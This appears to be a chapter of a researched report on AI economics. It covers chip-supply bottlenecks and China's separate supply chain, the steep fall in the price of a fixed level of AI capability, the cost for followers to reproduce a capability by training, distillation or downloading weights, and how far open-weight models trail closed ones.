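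A rival manufacturer can't simply copy the plant either. Each step of fabrication takes substantial expertise to master, and combining the steps takes still more (Stanford, 2026). Engineers learn much of this expertise on the production line. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because its production and research teams have to work closely together. It also expects its newer overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later, so moving production is costly even for the company that owns the know-how.

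Wei says that there are "no shortcuts" for newcomers such as Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips. As a competitor, Wei has an interest in saying this, but history supports him, because the number of leading-edge manufacturers has fallen for decades while many companies have become rich enough to try. If Terafab or Rapidus succeeded within a few years, that would be good evidence that know-how is a weaker barrier than it seems.

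AI laboratories also have unwritten know-how, such as which experiments are worth running and how to rescue a failing training run. A rival needs this know-how to develop the next model, but it could use the current one without it if it had the file of weights, which already contains the result. A chip plant has no comparable file that would let a rival make chips without the plant's know-how.

Stewart reports an estimate that the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30–60 million AI agents at the same time using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper Chinese model. The supply of chips therefore limits the use of the most demanding models far more than the use of cheap ones.

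### Does AI inherit its suppliers' concentration?

If AI cannot exist without TSMC and ASML, it might seem to be as concentrated as they are. The shortages of 2026 support part of this argument. Three links in the chain held back the supply of AI chips:

- **Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. In July 2026 Wei joked that he was jealous of the 86% gross margin at one memory company, compared with 67.7% at TSMC.
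- **Wafers.** In April, Wei expected TSMC's capacity to remain very tight through 2027. He later said that demand should stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, though it might dip along the way.
- **Packaging.** Manufacturers have to join the processor and its memory into a single unit. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

Large buyers could not remove these limits quickly, even with a trillion dollars a year to spend. TSMC is adding three 3-nanometre plants, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, but they will start volume production between early 2027 and 2028. On Wei's figures, a plant begun at the end of 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. Packaging limits may ease sooner, since Intel offers an alternative that TSMC welcomes. AI companies are subject to their suppliers' bottlenecks and long lead times,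 and a war or earthquake in Taiwan would affect nearly all of them at once.

Frontier AI need not be limited to as few firms as chip fabrication, because a single chip supplier can serve many customers, as TSMC does. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so a training run on 100,000 chips would use 0.5% of them. In principle, that stock could support dozens of frontier developers. The actual number depends on who can pay for the chips and how suppliers ration them.

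Evidence is mixed on whether rationing favours large customers. Wei said in April that TSMC does not favour some customers over others. In July, an analyst suggested that its five largest customers were becoming a bigger share of its business than ever. Wei disagreed, pointing to the many new companies entering the AI industry. But shortages favour companies that can commit money years ahead. Even Anthropic, a large customer, paid significantly more for the capacity it rented at short notice in the third quarter, and a start-up would probably fare worse.

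### China's separate supply chain

China is the best test of whether a determined country can escape its dependence on TSMC. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has lost access to the company because of American export controls. It now relies on a separate manufacturing chain, which produced roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's count. AI chips can therefore be made without TSMC, but this chain produces far too few to replace it.

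One obstacle is that Chinese plants can't buy EUV scanners. SMIC had nevertheless made chips of the 7-nanometre class by 2022, using older scanners to expose the finest layers several times. This is expensive because, as New Electronics explains, exposing a layer twice means either processing half as many wafers at that stage or buying twice as many scanners. The extra steps also make defects more likely. High-bandwidth memory is another obstacle, because it is also hard for China to produce and subject to export controls.

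China has filled some of the gap with smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing power, though the range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records are consistent with smuggling on this scale. According to Stewart, Chinese figures show servers worth $3.8 billion arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China.

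China has fewer chips, but Stewart still lists six leading Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Their combined AI revenue is about a tenth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Scarce computing power may explain part of that difference, but so may lower prices and the practice, common among Chinese developers, of publishing model weights, which lets customers run the models without paying the developers.

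## How fast does the price of using a given AI capability fall?

Companies spend more every year to build frontier models, but once a model reaches a given level of performance, the price of using AI at that level falls steeply. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that this price has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Some other studies find much slower falls, largely because they track different prices. The price of using the best model available, however, has tended to rise.

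### Finding the cheapest model for a given score

Roodman and his colleague Luke Emberson used five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For various scores, they worked out the cheapest way to reach each one at different dates.

The cost of using a single model can vary, because users can often choose how long it works on a question. Working longer costs more and usually raises the score, so each model has a curve of score against cost. As 王 explains, the researchers overlaid the curves of different models and took the lowest cost at each score. That lowest cost falls as newer models come out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this kind of measure "expenditure at fixed score".

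*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

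That example is unusually dramatic. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 40-fold in the same time. The average is a fall of 47% a quarter, which leaves 53% of the price. Over four quarters, that compounds to the yearly figure:

0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.079 ≈ 1 ÷ 13

A task that costs $100 today would therefore cost about $8 after one year and 62 cents after two. The result depends on the kind of task and on how recently a model first managed it:

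| Case | Fall per quarter | $100 task after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | $7.90 | $0.62 |
| Slowest benchmark, a game | 39% | $13.80 | $1.92 |
| Fastest benchmark, in mathematics | 52% | $5.30 | $0.28 |
| Performance level just reached | 66%, slowing to 32% | About $3 | $0.30–0.40 |
| Performance level reached two years ago | 32% | $21.40 | $4.57 |

The fourth row shows the result if the decline slows steadily over the two years, and the last row shows the result if it stays at 32%. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up and the technology improves. A price forecast for a year ahead that uses the 13-fold average will probably be too high for a brand-new capability and too low for an old one.

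Prices can also stay flat for a while. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how the price of one kind of task will change over a few months.

### Electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing

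Roodman and Bye compare AI with four technologies that became much cheaper. They report, for instance, that the price of AI performance has halved 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries. TechSpot notes that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or by half roughly every five years. At a decline of 47% a quarter, the price of AI performance halves every 3.3 months.

| Technology | Period | How many times faster AI's price has fallen | Approximate time for the price to halve |
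|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed performance | 2021–26 | – | 3.3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–22 | 4 | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 5 years |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 15 years |

The periods come from Stewart. The main weakness of the comparison is that it sets five years of AI prices against two to eight decades of the others, and a long average hides any short stretch in which a price fell much faster. The AI series is also less reliable in its first two years, because Roodman and Bye rely on "coarser evidence" until detailed measurements begin in 2023.

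The goods also differ in kind. A kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1973 as in 1892, but two models with the same exam score may differ greatly in what else they can do. Cheaper chips are also one reason AI gets cheaper, so the price trends for AI and computing are not independent. Even if the estimated rate for AI were four times the true rate, AI's price would still be falling as fast as that of DNA sequencing, the fastest of the four.

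### Why other estimates differ

Estimates made before Roodman's report ranged from a few-fold a year to several hundred-fold. In an earlier analysis for Epoch AI, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Adamczewski (2025) looked at the price per token, the unit of text (often a word or part of one) by which companies usually charge. Across six benchmarks, the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls had all come in the latest year, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

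Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price. They attribute the slower decline partly to this method, because newer models often use more tokens. Their data also included many more models per benchmark and began in April 2024, after an early phase of price decline that may have been unusually rapid.

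Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models by score. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. This fits Roodman's finding that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a level of performance. It also means that any average depends heavily on the mix of recent and old performance levels the researchers include.

| Study | Period | What it tracks | Fall per year |
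|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | April 2023 to March 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark, adjusted for score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Since 2023 | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | List prices per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

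*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is the outlier, with an estimated price decline of about 40% a year and a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. At that rate, a $100 task would still cost $60 after one year and $36 after two. Zhu combined benchmark scores into a single capability scale and estimated how the price of equally capable models changed from month to month. Zhu's index covers both cheap and expensive models, while Roodman follows only the cheapest model at each capability level.

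Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhu found that individual models' prices fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, and half of it came in February and September 2025, two months with important releases. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

A customer therefore sees a price fall like Roodman's 13-fold one only by switching to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears. A company that keeps the same model for two years, perhaps because it has tested its software with that model, may save very little.

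### Chips, models, serving and margins

Better chips, models that need less computation, more efficient ways of running them, and lower profit margins can each make a given level of performance cheaper, and their effects multiply. If chips become 1.5 times as cost-effective, better models and software cut the computing cost of each answer by a further factor of three, and sellers halve the ratio of price to cost, the price falls to a ninth of what it was.

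Better data and distillation help small models catch up with older, larger ones. This saves money because the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use, at about two operations per weight. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token, so a model with 7 billion that performs equally well needs a tenth as many. Many developers also adopt a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, this design offered the best value at moderate and high costs.

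Operators can also run the same model more efficiently. They can store its weights with fewer digits, which saves memory, or process many customers' requests together so that the chips load the weights once for all of them. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one.

To separate technical progress from margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can offer these, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. They divided the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year that they attribute to better models and software. This contributed more than either hardware or competition. The estimate is imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence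 Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold and notes that the estimate rests on two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short period.

Combining these results with Roodman's gives a rough idea of what margins might have contributed. If computing becomes 1.5 times cheaper each year, as it did on average between 1940 and 2001, then:

13 ÷ (1.5 × 3) ≈ 2.9

Shrinking margins and differences between the studies would have to explain the remaining factor of about three a year. That remainder almost disappears if technical progress is at the top of its interval, but if it is at the bottom, mark-ups would have to shrink more than fivefold a year, which no industry could keep up for long. Hardware probably lowered prices less in 2026 than it has on average, because memory prices soared and AI companies competed for scarce chips.

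Competition intensified in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that OpenAI greatly reduced the prices of several models after the release of Kimi K3, a much cheaper Chinese model that performed almost as well as the leading ones. But sellers can't keep cutting prices indefinitely by accepting lower margins. A seller that charges five times its costs can cut its price fivefold and still break even, but any further reduction has to come from lower costs.

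### Test scores, subsidies and longer answers

Models can score well on well-known tests because developers deliberately trained them to, or because the questions leaked into the training data. A small new model may then match an older one's score without matching its ability, which would make the price seem to fall faster than it did. Zhu checked nine benchmarks for leaked questions and found signs consistent with leaks in six. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it roughly halved the estimated rate of price decline under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

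Roodman found large falls on all five benchmarks, so no single leaked test can explain the result, though several might have leaked. If the same correction applied to Roodman's estimate, a fall that now appears to take one year would take two. The price would then fall about 3.6-fold (√13) a year, and a $100 task would cost $28 after one year and about $8 after two. That would still be faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

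Another objection is that prices may be low because investors are subsidizing them. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that the curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Subsidies could make prices lower than they would otherwise be, but they would have to grow very quickly to explain the trend. Suppose sellers went from charging the full cost to charging a tenth of it over two years. At Roodman's rate, prices fell about 170-fold in that time, so costs would still have fallen 17-fold, or about fourfold a year.

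The available evidence also suggests that AI companies do not usually subsidise their prices heavily. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on computing for customers, so its losses came from research and other expenses. In *How much do tokens really cost?*, Wickham (2026) argues that AI companies mostly do not sell tokens at a heavy loss. Wickham looks at Kimi K3, which many companies host because its weights are public. Independent hosts have little reason to subsidise another company's model, so their prices are a reasonable upper limit on what it costs to run.

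The rising number of tokens per task is a serious problem for some estimates but not for Roodman's, which uses the cost per question. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for one cent. A new "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, costs only $2 per million but uses 10,000 tokens. Its price per token is 80% lower, yet the answer costs two cents. Gundlach and colleagues also count the cost per question, in effect, because they price the whole test. Epoch AI's 2025 study used prices per token, but the distinction did not change the overall result. According to a passage quoted on the blog Simian Words, the largest gap the researchers found was between a 400-fold yearly fall in the price per token and a 200-fold fall in the cost of the evaluation.

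None of these measures covers the full cost of a finished piece of work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts, software around the model and someone to check the result. A $100 job might consist of $80 of AI use and $20 of human checking. If the AI price fell 13-fold each year and the checking cost stayed the same, the job would cost about $26 after one year and just over $20 after two.

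Evidence on the cost per completed task is mixed. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* found in August 2026 that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, based on measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhu used token counts from the same company and could not establish that the cost per task had fallen after adjusting for quality. However, Zhu had token counts from only one date and applied them to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Roodman's study, so Zhu concludes that the data cannot test Roodman's result.

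### The price of the best model

Customers who always want the best performance face rising prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning. They associate about half of the improvement in scores on the GPQA Diamond benchmark with higher spending on each test. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

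Suppose the best model performs a task for $100 today. If frontier prices rise at the low end of that range, a customer who switches to next year's best model will pay $300 for its best attempt at the same kind of task, while today's level of performance will cost $8.

Prices in 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens of output for Claude Fable, ten times the price of its weaker Haiku 4.5. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that prices kept falling for cheap and mid-range models, while those of the most capable held steady or fell more slowly. OpenAI raised the price of the fast version of its most powerful model, according to Tom's Hardware, which also describes months of complaints from heavy users about soaring bills.

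Long tasks add to those bills. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, can keep using tokens for hours. A screenshot in Wickham's article shows one session with an AI assistant for data science costing 94 cents on Kimi K3, a relatively cheap model. For the same amount, GPT-5.6 Luna could answer more than 2,000 GPQA Diamond questions.

Total spending can therefore rise while the price of each capability falls. CatalystNeuro relates this to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If its customers had bought only a fixed level of capability, at prices that fell 13-fold, their use would have had to grow about 180-fold to produce that increase. The real increase in use was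 probably much smaller, since many customers paid for better models instead.

The cheap and expensive ends of the market also differ in who controls the models. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in November 2025, open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and moderate cost on GPQA Diamond, while closed models mostly held the top scores. Customers who need the highest performance usually have to buy it from the company that developed the model, which can raise the price or refuse the sale. For older capabilities, customers can often choose among several companies that host the same open model, or run it themselves.

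## What does it cost others to reach the same capability later?

An organisation that wants a capability under its own control can train a model from scratch, train one on a stronger model's answers, or download another developer's published weights. The cost ranges from hundreds of millions of dollars to almost nothing, but the cheap options exist only because someone else has already paid to train an expensive model. In early December 2026, the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed model on sale.

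### Training from scratch

Better chips and methods lower the cost of training a model to a given level. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain from chips at about 1.3-fold a year. For methods, it cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer who needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a model in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. The two gains multiply, so the cost of training falls about 3.9-fold a year.

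*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives two older cases that are close to that rate. Training a model to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million at cloud prices in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

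Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the 2024 estimate for methods as 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold. They differ partly because researchers count different things. The threefold figure covers pre-training, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that better post-training, the refinement that follows, adds a further threefold a year. The table shows how each rate would change the cost of a $1 billion training run if chip prices stayed the same.

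| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the 2024 estimate | $250 million |
| 3-fold | Central 2024 estimate | $111 million |
| 6-fold | High end of the 2024 estimate | $28 million |
| 9-fold | Central estimate plus Anthropic's for post-training | $12 million |
| 60-fold | Highest recent estimate | $0.3 million |

At the lowest rate, only a large company could afford to replicate the model after two years. At the highest, a small one could.

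A steady yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe this progress. The 2024 estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. On a logarithmic scale, this switch accounts for 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, the transformer would have contributed about 760-fold and everything else about 13-fold. Today's developers already use transformers, so they can't get that gain again.

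The gain from better methods also depended on scale. For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of improvements may have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. Small developers may therefore benefit less from the same ideas than large ones.

Another approach is to look for newer models that match older ones with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this and again found a very wide range. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates alongside its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a few of its entries show how large the savings can be:

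| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Grok 4 within seven months using about 1/86 of the computation. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that computation would cost about $6 million, compared with $500 million for Grok 4. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 using about 1/11 of its computation. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and Moonshot may not have achieved the whole reduction independently, since Anthropic has accused it of training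 on Claude's answers.

### Why the largest spenders stay ahead

Falling costs help the leaders too. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe training as converting money into computation, at a rate set by chip prices, and then computation into performance, at a rate set by training methods. An improvement in either rate helps followers, which they call the access effect, and lets leaders reach higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

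Take a capability that costs $1 billion to create. If the cost of training it falls threefold a year, while spending on the largest training run grows 2.4-fold a year, then after two years:

cost of the original capability: $1 billion ÷ 3² ≈ $111 million

cost of a run at the frontier: $1 billion × 2.4² ≈ $5.8 billion

| Years later | Cost of the original capability | Cost of a run at the frontier |
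|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $5.8 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $13.8 billion |
| 4 | $12 million | $33 billion |

Many more organisations can afford $111 million than $1 billion, so the original capability spreads. But fewer can afford a frontier training run, which now costs 52 times as much as replicating the old capability.

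These rates also imply how far behind a follower should be. With 2.4 times the money and methods three times as efficient, the leader advances 7.2-fold a year. A follower that always spends a tenth as much would lag by:

log 10 ÷ log 7.2 ≈ 1.17 years, or 14 months

If the follower's budget stayed flat instead, its lag would grow by about five months every year.

In their basic model, Pilz, Heim and Brown assume constant budgets, equal access to better methods, and no use of other developers' models. They then relax each assumption. Rising budgets help the leaders, as the example shows, and so do in-house chips, such as Google's, and secrecy. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, so GPT-4's methods can spread only through leaks, departing employees or independent rediscovery.

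A performance ceiling would have the opposite effect, because followers can catch up completely once extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company that spent a hundred times more on the task today would gain almost nothing. But in trading or litigation, a slightly better model may win most of the time, so even a small lead can stay valuable.

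### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and said that training it had cost about $5.6 million. It reached that figure by pricing the chip-hours for the final run at an assumed rental rate:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The research firm SemiAnalysis gave V3 a combined score of 94.1 on four benchmarks, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out seven months earlier.

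DeepSeek stated that the published figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would take about two months to supply that many chip-hours. At an assumed $40,000 per installed chip, the cluster would have cost about $82 million, nearly 15 times the published figure.

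Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the experiments cost. If V3 resembled the older models that Cottier and colleagues examined, all the computation for its development would have cost between $7 million and $22 million. The true figure could be higher, because Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

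Even taken at face value, V3's $5.6 million fits the trend. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier, and its final training run cost an estimated $40 million, so the cost fell about 3.1-fold a year. V3's figure is based on rental prices, which tend to be about twice the amortised cost of owning chips, so a like-for-like comparison would give about 4.6-fold. V3 was also the better model, so the real improvement was larger still.

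DeepSeek then built R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, so its followers could spend less on finding out whether it would. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

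### Training on a stronger model's answers

To distill a model, a developer first needs a large set of its answers, which are cheap by the standards of AI development. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens from R1 are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability, and that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000 and 100 billion would cost $5 million.

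Training the student on them can cost even less. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a student with 32 billion weights would need:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

At GPT-4's cost per operation, that distillation comes to about $1,500. The sum is so small because DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already pre-trained on trillions of tokens and released for anyone to download. A developer without such a model would have to pay for pre-training first.

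Epoch AI compared the results for student models of different sizes. MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is the multiple-choice PhD-level science exam, which has four choices per question.

| Model | Weights in use per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
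| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's skill at competition mathematics but scored only slightly better than guessing on the science exam. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA Diamond. Judging distillation by one benchmark can therefore be very misleading.

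There is less evidence on how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of tasks. The open model Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the originals. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini versions do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI concludes, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

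Many followers have roughly a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Under the earlier assumptions, a tenfold gap should put a follower 14 months behind. If distillation made each unit of the follower's compute worth three to five times as much, the expected lag would fall to between four and seven months, close to what most studies now measure. This match doesn't prove that distillation explains the shorter lag, because followers also copy published methods and hire researchers from the leaders, though the leaders copy and hire from them too.

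Distillation can't put a follower ahead of the best model it can learn from, and the developer of a strong model can refuse to sell to competitors or offer the model only to selected customers. General reasoning skills usually also require large-scale reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to build a system for that training and pay for the compute.

### Downloading the weights

Downloading a published model costs almost nothing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary disk drive and takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit a second. But open models trail the best closed ones, so people who rely on them get the same capability later. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would avoid both the delay and the cost of training, though they would still have to pay to run the model.

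*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay with an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis. An open model's delay is the number of days since a closed model on sale first scored at least as well. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

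Kimi scored 337, the level of Claude Fable 5.1, and Ergo scored 323, the level of Claude Fable 5. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Earlier open models had similar lags on release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The leading laboratories may have had equally good models before selling them, in which case all of these figures understate their lead.

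The measured lag of open models behind the frontier depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average lags on its Capabilities Index of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months on hacking skills in October 2026. After testing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking at four to seven months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

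| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, Ergo | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
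| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open models look better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones, perhaps because their developers train for the well-known tests. The lag in late 2026 is therefore plausibly 3 to 10 months, shorter for familiar tasks and longer for unfamiliar ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a longer lag of 6 to 18 months, but that covers the whole history of open models.

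The gap between open models and the frontier shows no clear trend towards zero. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extended the trend lines to predict when open models would catch up. On the predicted day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The lag also depends on companies' decisions to publish, which can change quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay supporting open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also shown signs of closing more of its models. Baidu did the opposite and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. If the strongest open developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow even if training costs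 kept falling.

### What it costs to run a copy

Amazon's Ergo is free, but running it takes expensive hardware. Raschka lists it as having 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. All the weights have to fit in the chips' fast memory while the model runs, and at one byte each they take up 1.1 terabytes. Four of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, could just hold them. A server with eight chips leaves room for data on the conversations in progress. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the hardware costs $400,000. Someone who needs the model only occasionally could rent eight chips for $256 per eight-hour day, at $4 per chip-hour.

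How many people one server can serve depends on its speed. Each token takes about 110 billion operations, two for each weight in use. A B300 can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, but generating text might achieve only 5% of that:

8 chips × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5% ÷ 110 billion ≈ 16,000 tokens a second

One server, at about $400,000, can run about 330 agents that each produce 50 tokens a second, which works out to roughly $1,200 of hardware per agent. Running a million agents at once would take about 3,000 servers costing $1.2 billion, plus a building and electricity. Long tasks could raise the cost, since each agent would have less than four gigabytes of memory for its own data.

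Serving many customers is expensive. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for customers in the first half of 2026, a rate of nearly $5 billion a year. A competitor that got Anthropic's models for free and served the same customers as efficiently would still have to pay about that much.

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The agent figure grew faster because it reflects more than raw speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also counts memory and communication between chips, which often limit how fast a model can generate text.

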